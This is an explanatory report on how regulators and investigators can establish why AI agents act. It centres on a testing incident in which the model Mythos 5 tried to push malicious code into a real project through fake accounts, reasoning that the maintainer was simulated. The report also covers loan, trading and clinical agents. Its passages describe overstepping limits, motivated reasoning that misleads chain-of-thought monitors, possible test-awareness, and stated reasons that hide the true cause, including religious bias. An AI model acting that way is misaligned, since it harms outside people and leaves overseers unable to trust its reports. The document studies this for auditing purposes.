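From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests, 43 of them with Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept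 it.

In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said in August that it wasn't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Giving the model the facts should have stopped it if it had made an honest mistake, but should have made little difference if it would have gone ahead anyway.

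Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the incident, tested this with counterfactual reruns:

1. They took the original run up to the point where the model was about to submit the code, and compacted it into a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise.
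3. In one set of runs, the model continued its task from the edited summary. A simulator made up the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. In another, they asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

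The original summary had described real people as part of a simulation, so compaction can add a false claim as well as lose a rule. But the model attacked just as readily after the researchers removed that description, so a lack of accurate information doesn't explain why it continued. The model was capable of stopping, as its response to the explicit prohibition shows. At this stage of the run, it seems to have prioritized finishing the task over facts about harm, but usually prioritized a direct order over finishing the task. The prohibition always came with the 16 clarifications, so the experiment doesn't show how well the prohibition would work without them.

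### Why the answers and actions differed

A direct question makes the model consider harm, which may never come up during a long task. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which models attacked, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect limits, may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model.

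Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a gap between what they said about harm and what they did. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5 and two older Claude models.

An agent's answer about a rule gives an auditor evidence that the agent can state the rule, but only weak evidence that the rule governs what the agent does. The loan agent might correctly say that an applicant at 41% should go to a human, then decline that applicant when the case returns to the queue.

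The researchers also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was a bot. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so by Bayes' rule the file should barely have changed the odds that the maintainer was a bot. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions.

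As its attack went on, the model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge whether anything in the tool results supported this claim. Claude Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model favours conclusions that let it carry on. They think it was probably motivated to complete the assigned task, but describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. Anthropic also concluded that the model had no aims beyond the task, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

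Such reasoning can mislead monitors that read the chain of thought. In one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A loan agent that wrote "this applicant would be declined on review anyway" could mislead a monitor in the same way.

### Before and after the attack began

Anthropic ran its own replays, and one of its results seems at first to contradict AISI's. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of reruns that began from a point before it. When the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, Infobae reports, the rate fell to 13%. At least 84% of the attacks in the unedited reruns therefore depended on that warning being absent. Once an attack was under way, however, the model stopped in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted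 explicit evidence that the developers were real.

The two sets of results are consistent because AISI's reruns began late, after the model had approached the maintainer. Facts about harm strongly affected whether the model started the plan but had little effect once it was under way. Anthropic calls this momentum, and suggests that the model's notes on its progress made the plan look already checked. An auditor who reran only the last step would conclude that warnings don't work. The loan agent may likewise have decided to decline when it read the employer record, before the point where such a rerun would begin.

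### Limits of the replays

A replay is informative only if the model behaves as it would in a real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main results because it recognised the simulation too often. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs in those scenarios, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The successor was also much more likely to suspect that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

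Models that held back also gave different reasons. Opus 5 and several others mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. An action log would show the same restraint in both groups, but the models stopped by obstacles might attack if attacking became easier.

The researchers had the raw chain of thought. When they ran the replays with summarised reasoning instead, 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. They believe these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An auditor who had only the summary could wrongly conclude that the agent had objected to its task.

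### What each method could answer

The OpenAI investigators had a far larger record, while AISI and Anthropic could change the facts and run the model again:

| Question | OpenAI agents: reading the record | Mythos 5: rerunning with changes |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the subgoals come from? | Often from another agent's message | The agent's own search, after permitted methods failed |
| What was the goal? | Mainly to understand the scorer, judging by reasoning, messages and conduct | Probably to complete the task |
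| What took priority? | The shared project over the rules, by the agents' own account | The task over facts about harm, once the attack had begun |
| Did the stated reason drive the action? | Untested, because the main model was unavailable | Correcting it changed the answers but not the attack |
| Why did the agent have these tendencies? | Outside the agreed scope | Untested, because AISI lacked details of the training |

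Investigators of a loan agent that works with other agents would need both the messages between the agents and reruns of the model. The lender can save the messages itself, but reruns are possible only while the model is still available. OpenAI understandably cut off access to a model that had just attacked another company, and a provider might do the same after a serious failure at a bank. The lender's contract should therefore state whether investigators could still run the exact model, under supervision, after the provider has withdrawn it.

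## What must a financial firm be able to explain?

Financial rules require firms to produce a record of what happened, give reasons for particular decisions, and understand a model well enough to use it safely. Full logs can supply the record, and supervisors give firms considerable freedom in how they show understanding. Giving reasons is harder. Incident investigators can leave an agent's motive unresolved, but a lender that refuses an application must state its reasons accurately, and the log contains only the agent's own account of those reasons.

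### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The statement must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or missed a qualifying score. Lenders that use machine learning have the same duty to give specific and accurate reasons, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026).

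The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rule doesn't require an account of what happened inside a neural network.

It is unclear what "considered" means for an agent. The loan agent read the employment record, so in a weak sense it considered employment even if the record didn't affect its decision. But a factor that didn't affect the decision can hardly have been a principal reason for the refusal. The commentary covers scoring systems, whose factors a lender can list, and people who judge applications, whom a lender can ask for their reasons. A language-model agent judges applications much as a loan officer does, but the lender can't assume that the agent would report its reasons accurately.

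The CFPB applied the rule to complex algorithms in Circular 2022-03. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *AI Explainability* (2026) quotes the bureau's conclusion that a lender may not use such an algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A circular gives the bureau's reading of the law but creates no duty of its own, so the Act and the regulation bind the lender whatever the circular's status. Because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, a lender would be unwise to base its procedures on any one circular.

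### A notice for the declined applicant

The agent gave "high debt and unstable employment" as its reason for declining the applicant with a 41% ratio. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons, and the lender could translate the agent's words into two of them:

> We declined your application for these principal reasons:
> 1. Excessive obligations in relation to income
> 2. Temporary or irregular employment

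The log supports both statements as facts about the applicant, but whether they are true as reasons depends on which decision path the agent followed:

| What decided the case | "Excessive obligations" | "Irregular employment" | Missing from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employment history | True if the debt added weight | True | Nothing |
| The deadline | Misleading | False | The deadline |
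| The employer's location | Misleading | False, unless employment also counted | The location |

In the last two rows, citing the debt is misleading rather than plainly false, because the debt did play a part. An applicant with a ratio of 30% would not have been a borderline case, and the agent would probably have approved the loan. But the lender's policy is to refer applicants at 41%, so the notice implies a limit that the lender doesn't have. The applicant might spend a year paying off debt, even though the same application would have had a different result on an afternoon with a different queue.

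The lender can't tell from the log which row applies, but it could use the 30 days to find out. The 400 reruns with and without the deadline would take less than four hours, even if run one after another at 30 seconds each. If the lender learned from them that the deadline had probably been decisive and still sent the notice, it would be giving reasons it had good grounds to think were wrong.

The refusal broke the lender's policy on every path, so the lender should take the simpler remedy of reopening this applicant's case and sending it to a human, who will make a new decision with their own reasons.

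Refusals that the policy allows are harder to explain. Suppose the agent may use its judgement below 40%, and it declines someone at 38% for unstable employment. The log shows no breach, no human has looked at the case, and the lender has only the agent's stated reason to put in the notice. The lender would have to test that reason or let fixed rules make the decision instead.

### Explanations under European law

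Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which means more than a list of factors. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

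The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A European lender could produce that kind of explanation by rerunning the agent with changed inputs. It might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their monthly debts had been $1,950 (a debt-to-income ratio of 39%) instead of $2,050. Because the agent's decisions vary from run to run, an honest lender would report how often the agent refused, for example that refusals fell from 62 in 100 runs to 5 in 100.

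An explanation of this form can still miss the cause. The deadline concerns the lender's queue, not the applicant, so a lender that varied only personal data would never discover its effect. The applicant could receive a correct statement about debt without learning why the agent refused the application instead of referring it. The Court's broader wording probably covers this situation, since a habit of closing cases before a deadline is part of the procedure the lender actually applied. The employer's address fits the suggested method more easily, because it is information about where the applicant works.

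The ruling also limits what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that claims this protection must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A provider's decision to withhold raw reasoning is therefore not final.

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system has a separate right to ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Amendments in 2026 moved the main duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but the rules it relies on to classify systems as high-risk were, so applicants probably can't use the new right before December 2027.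 Even then, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

### Records of what an agent did

Record-keeping duties are easier to meet because they mostly concern actions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's outcomes difficult to trace or explain. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. OpenTelemetry's default trace would not record all of this.

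These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to generative AI as to any other tool. A brokerage firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and agents can be hard to supervise under such a system. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that they may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

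Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a credit application, and any recorded information used in evaluating it, for 25 months after the decision. That wording arguably covers an agent's chain of thought, since the agent reads it back while deciding. If so, a lender that discards the chain of thought after a week may be discarding a record it is required to keep.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to contain written reasoning. These duties also start in December 2027.

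In October 2026, Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit agents' decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). They also asked how banks stop agents from exceeding their authority and how they can shut agents down.

One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions.

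Banks need these records to repair harm as well as to explain it. Under the framework described in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), a bank finds everyone affected by an error, assesses the harm to each person and checks independently that it has put things right. If the loan agent refused borderline applicants because of the deadline, the lender could find them from two recorded fields, the ratio and who made the decision, without knowing the agent's reasons. If the cause was the employer's location, the affected applicants could have any ratio, so the lender would have to discover the cause before it could identify them.

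### Understanding the model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance that US banks had followed on managing the risks of models. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes how a bank should test a model, validate it before use and compare its outputs with later outcomes. Independent experts with the standing to force changes should also challenge the model. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance accepts that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

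In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In the loan case, the guidance would cover the model behind a conventional credit score in the applicant's file, but not the calculation of the 41% ratio or the agent that turned these figures into a refusal.

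A bank still has obligations for the tools that the exclusion covers. The guidance was never binding, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In the same footnote, the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the right controls for tools outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, concludes that these tools remain subject to the general expectations for banks. Regulation B applies to a refusal whether or not it came from a "model" as the guidance defines the term.

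The exclusion leaves banks without an agreed method for validating an agent. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models at the same time, and the agencies promised a request for information that would cover generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring risk report had already listed a lack of explainability and evolving approaches to validation among the challenges of advanced AI.

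The November framework partly fills this gap. Its scope includes credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers by weighing seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the tier below. The loan agent would therefore probably move up a tier if the lender let it refuse applicants without a human involved.

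Another factor is explainability. Legal 500 reports that the test is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as refusal notices. An examiner could read this test in two ways. One who asked only for a sensible reason on file would accept the loan agent's refusal, because the agent wrote a rationale next to it. But a refusal notice has to be accurate, so a rationale is sufficient only if it describes what led to the refusal. An examiner who read the test this way would ask how the lender had checked that it did.

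*Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, has argued for shifting from academic analysis of language models to explaining decisions. This would suit refusal notices, since each concerns one decision. Lenders would still have to show that their explanations were accurate.

Supervisors also want people to be able to intervene. Under the OCC's framework, a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or halt an action. Clicking an approval button is not necessarily meaningful oversight, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay alert to the tendency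 to trust machines too much. A reviewer who sees the agent's reason, "high debt and unstable employment", at the top of the loan file might simply agree, so the lender could have the reviewer decide before reading it.

Buying the model from someone else doesn't remove these responsibilities. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a bank generally remains accountable when a vendor supplies its AI, even if the vendor built its product on another company's model. The bank may have no contract with that company, but would need its cooperation to run any test on the model's activations.

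Securities regulators face the same problem. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their global association, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets, which Mondaq summarises. It warns that systems that are hard to interpret may limit a firm's ability to diagnose the root causes of incidents. It also distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What the human does | In the loan case |
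|---|---|---|
| In control | Uses or ignores the system's output | An officer decides, with the agent's notes to hand |
| In the loop | Must approve before the system acts | An officer approves each refusal |
| On the loop | Can stop the system from acting | Refusals go out unless an officer objects |
| Out of the loop | Nothing | The agent refuses alone |

The lender's policy calls for a human to decide borderline cases, but the agent decided this one alone. A supervisor who classified the system by its written policy would have placed it at the wrong level.

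The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no new rules for AI. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026), the regulator relies on existing frameworks, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a business. FOW (2026) reports that the FCA said in June it would publish examples of good and poor practice and was discussing governance, testing, customer outcomes and explainability with firms. The paper followed on 19 October. A review for the FCA also left both frameworks unchanged, though according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regulator is expected to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Under this approach, a bank executive is answerable for the loan agent's results but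 does not have to explain how its neural network produced them.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents and scale controls, including explainability, to the risk of each use. Like their American and British counterparts, the proposals leave firms to decide how much explanation a particular use needs.

### Trading agents checked against their records

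Researchers have begun to measure how well financial agents' stated reasons hold up when checked. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade ten stocks from Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market between 2 March and 30 June 2026. Each model managed a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade at real market prices three times a day. Before each decision, the researchers froze the news, company announcements and prices that the models could consult. After deciding, the model had to submit a report giving its reasons.

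The researchers worked out what each model had really traded from the change in its holdings, so they didn't depend on its report. They then applied eight checks of three kinds:

- **Execution:** whether the model's report, its order and the system's response all matched the change in the account.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources it cited supported its reasoning, and whether it dealt with the important facts available at the time.
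- **Account and consistency:** whether it described its holdings, cash and profits correctly, and whether its successive judgements about a stock fitted together.

To judge omissions, the researchers listed the important facts before looking at the model's report, the direction of its trade or later prices. This matters because someone who already knows that a share fell can easily find a warning the model should have mentioned. Two annotators with finance backgrounds independently applied the evidence and account checks and agreed about 96% of the time.

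The models traded on 1,070 occasions, and 73% of these had at least one gap. A gap could be a confirmed fault or a check that the records couldn't settle. Gaps in the evidence were by far the most common, at 67% of occasions, and nearly all of them included a confirmed fault. Results for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Execution gaps | Evidence gaps | Account and consistency gaps | Any gap |
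|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4% | 65.0% | 8.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 76.9% | 53.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol (later run on the same data) | 0.0% | 42.7% | 0.0% | 42.7% |

Qwen3 235B submitted a valid report every time it traded, but a quarter of the reports described trades that didn't match its account. A firm that checked only whether a report existed would have missed this. The newer GPT-6 Sol made no such errors in 96 trades, but 41 of those trades still had gaps in the evidence. More capable models may therefore report their actions accurately well before they give complete reasons for them.

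A high return didn't guarantee that a model had good reasons for its trades either. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return of the 13 models, 10.8%, but it had gaps more than two-thirds of the times it traded.

Liu and colleagues also tested what would have happened without the flagged trades. Removing those with evidence gaps raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points, but removing the same number of buys and sales at random raised it by about 5.3 points, and chance could explain the difference. Risk-adjusted measures of return improved more clearly. Each model ran only once, on ten stocks in one period, so the link between weak reasons and poor trades remains uncertain.

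These checks compare an agent's reasons with the record but don't test what caused the trade. A model could cite its sources correctly, address every important fact and still have bought a share because the share's name came first in the list. In the loan example, the checks might flag the agent's failure to address the referral rule, if the reviewers counted that rule as an important fact, but not the influence of the employer's location.

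The loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues tested what caused a model's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two applications that differed only in the applicant's religion and refused the other, citing debt. A lender that drafted the refusal notice from this reasoning would have told the applicant that debt was the problem, although the approved applicant had the same debt.

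## What must a healthcare provider be able to explain?

A lender has to tell a refused applicant why, but a patient whose message ends up at the bottom of a nurse's list normally hears nothing. Suppose a clinic's agent sorts patient messages so that a nurse can deal with the most important ones first. At 4:45 one afternoon, it puts three messages in this order:

| Position | Message | Waiting time | Estimated time to answer |
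|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a repeat of a blood-pressure prescription | 6 hours | 1 minute |
| 2 | Asks whether to fast before a blood test | 26 hours | 2 minutes |
| 3 | Mentions tiredness and dark stools since the weekend | 2 hours | 15 minutes |

The nurse answers the first two, then leaves to help a colleague. The third patient takes a blood thinner, and dark stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. A doctor doesn't diagnose the bleeding until the next day.

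The log records the order, but not how the agent weighed urgency, waiting time and ease of reply. The agent may have recognised the danger and still preferred messages the nurse could clear quickly. Or it may have put urgency first but failed to treat dark stools as a warning sign. The clinic could correct a preference for quick replies by changing the agent's instructions, whereas an agent that misses symptoms might need a fixed list of warning signs or a different model.

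A reviewer could tell these explanations apart by replacing "dark stools" with "vomiting blood" and running the agent many times. If the message usually moves to the top, the agent puts urgency first and probably misjudged the original symptom. If it stays at the bottom, the reviewer could cut the message's estimated answering time to one minute and see whether that moves it up.

These reruns need the whole queue, because a message's position depends on the other messages. The reviewer would also need the clinic's instructions, the patient records that the agent opened, the model version and any written reasoning. Evidence about the nurse matters too, because if the nurse's screen showed all three messages in full, the agent's ordering of them was only part of the reason for the delay.

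Healthcare rules cover whether a clinician can check a recommendation, who opened a patient's record and whether a medical device is safe, but they don't specifically require a clinic to establish why its agent ranked one patient above another.

### The FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them:

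| Condition for the exclusion | The message agent |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces | Meets this unless it interprets photos, for example of a rash |
| It works with medical information such as symptoms and test results | Probably meets this |
| It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement | Unclear, because an order of messages isn't obviously such a recommendation |
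| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them | Doubtful if the nurse sees only the order |

The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. If software fails a condition, the FDA may regulate it as a device and require clearance or approval before sale. The test therefore mainly affects the company that makes the software, and it doesn't entitle the patient to an explanation.

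The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose and required inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It asks for a summary of the method, such as the logic or the type of statistical model, and doesn't mention anything like a record of a network's activations.

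Two of the FDA's examples show what this means for prioritisation. Both involve software that ranks approved treatments using a database of clinical studies:

- **Cancer drugs:** The software shows the basis for the ranking, gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. It meets the fourth condition.
- **Depression treatments:** The software identifies the patient information it used, but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies. It fails the condition and is a device.

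The doctor can check the cancer ranking against the studies without knowing what happened inside the software. But no study determines how many hours of waiting should outweigh a given symptom when the agent orders the three messages, so the clinic would have to decide this itself. If it adopted a rule such as "warning signs first, then waiting time", the nurse could check the agent's order against it.

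The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. It says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the machine didn't prompt them, as when the nurse leaves the third message unread.

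The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules for software that would otherwise qualify but offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This policy can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking. The same tool remains a regulated device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The agency still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. This makes it hard to say whether the limit covers the message agent, because most messages can wait for hours but a few can't, and the clinic relies on the agent to tell them apart.

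### Why the test fits agents poorly

The FDA's examples mostly describe software that takes specified inputs and produces one recommendation or list, whereas an agent chooses many of its own inputs. It might read the third patient's message without opening the medication list that mentions the blood thinner. The nurse could then review every fact the agent used and still miss the blood thinner. The FDA's advice to flag missing data helps only if developers have specified which data the agent should collect.

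Some steps also shape a clinician's decision without looking like recommendations. An agent that shortens the third message to "patient reports tiredness" has removed the most important symptom before it ranks anything. If the nurse sees only the summary, the message's low ranking looks reasonable.

Checking a long ranking is also much harder than checking one recommendation. A ranking of 40 messages implies 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairwise comparisons. The nurse will start at the top, although the most dangerous mistakes are at the bottom. Reviewing every message would take at least as long as reading them all without the agent, so the clinic would lose the time it hoped to save.

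A developer could apply the FDA's test separately to each step that changes what the clinician sees, including the search, the summary and the ranking. The nurse might then see the patient's original words, the records the agent opened and the rule for ordering messages. The guidance doesn't describe this approach for agents, and Covington lists AI among the subjects it doesn't address.

### A rollback for certified health records

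Clinicians often use AI through electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying these systems. In 2024, 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system. Some Medicare payments to providers depend on certification.

An earlier rule required developers of certified systems to manage the risks of predictive tools and to support "source attributes" for decision-support tools. Source attributes are facts about a tool's design and testing, and for AI tools people often call the collection a model card. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

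Less than two years later, ONC decided to drop these requirements. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule removes the source attributes and the risk-management duties on 28 December, so both remain in force until then. Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. When it proposed the change, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

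TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criteria unchanged. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, which it could propose before the end of the year.

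Both sides may be right about the disclosures. A nurse with a full inbox has little reason to open a model card, but the people who choose the hospital's software have a reason to read it. The card might show them that the developer had never tested the agent on patient messages. It would not show why the agent ranked one message third, so the rollback mainly removes evidence that hospitals could use to choose a tool and plan tests of it.

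Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because many capabilities will now depend on contracts and market expectations. Small clinics will probably have less power to negotiate than large hospital groups. ONC had also presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with federal rules against discrimination in decision-support tools. Discrimination law still applies after the rollback, but providers will have to find the relevant facts elsewhere.

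### Access logs and European device law

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, requires providers to have "audit controls", which are ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. A log of this activity might show that the agent opened the third patient's message at 4:44 but never opened the medication list. That would be valuable evidence, because the agent couldn't have taken account of a blood thinner it hadn't read about. If the agent had opened the list, the log wouldn't show whether the blood thinner affected the ranking.

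A clinic can make these logs more useful by giving the agent its own account. If the agent uses a nurse's login, a reviewer may not be able to tell which of them opened a record. HIPAA also gives patients the right to access records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. That right could arguably extend to an agent's saved reasoning.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The Regulation has no exemption like the American one for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

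The Regulation focuses on safety and performance. Manufacturers must evaluate their devices clinically, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. They must also design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. An agent that puts the bleeding patient first in one run and last in the next would struggle to meet this requirement, however good its explanations were. The EU AI Act also requires logging and human oversight for many of these devices.

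A clinic that builds an agent on a general-purpose model may take on responsibilities of its own, because the provider may not have intended the model for medical use. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Regulation, including its rules for classifying software.

### What medical reasoning leaves out

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is generally harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In one of OpenAI's intervention tests of the model, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", the monitor has to judge whether a change to the input influenced the answer. OpenAI leaves out results where fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect, because they contain too little influence for the monitor to find.

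In this health test, Astra's chain of thought justified answers that the change had shifted by giving reasons that seemed independent of the change, even when the reasoning was longer. In a related test, "Health Queries: Missing Evidence", longer reasoning largely closed the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A hospital therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will reveal every influence on a medical answer.

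On the same patient-opinion test, Astra disclosed using the added information in its final answers more often than Sol did, which OpenAI calls a clear improvement in faithfulness. Both results compare Astra with Sol, so they don't show whether Astra disclosed the influence more often in its answers than in its reasoning. Still, they give a hospital a reason to keep both the answers and the reasoning and compare them. If the answer lists the patient's opinion as a factor and the reasoning doesn't mention it, a reviewer knows the reasoning is incomplete.

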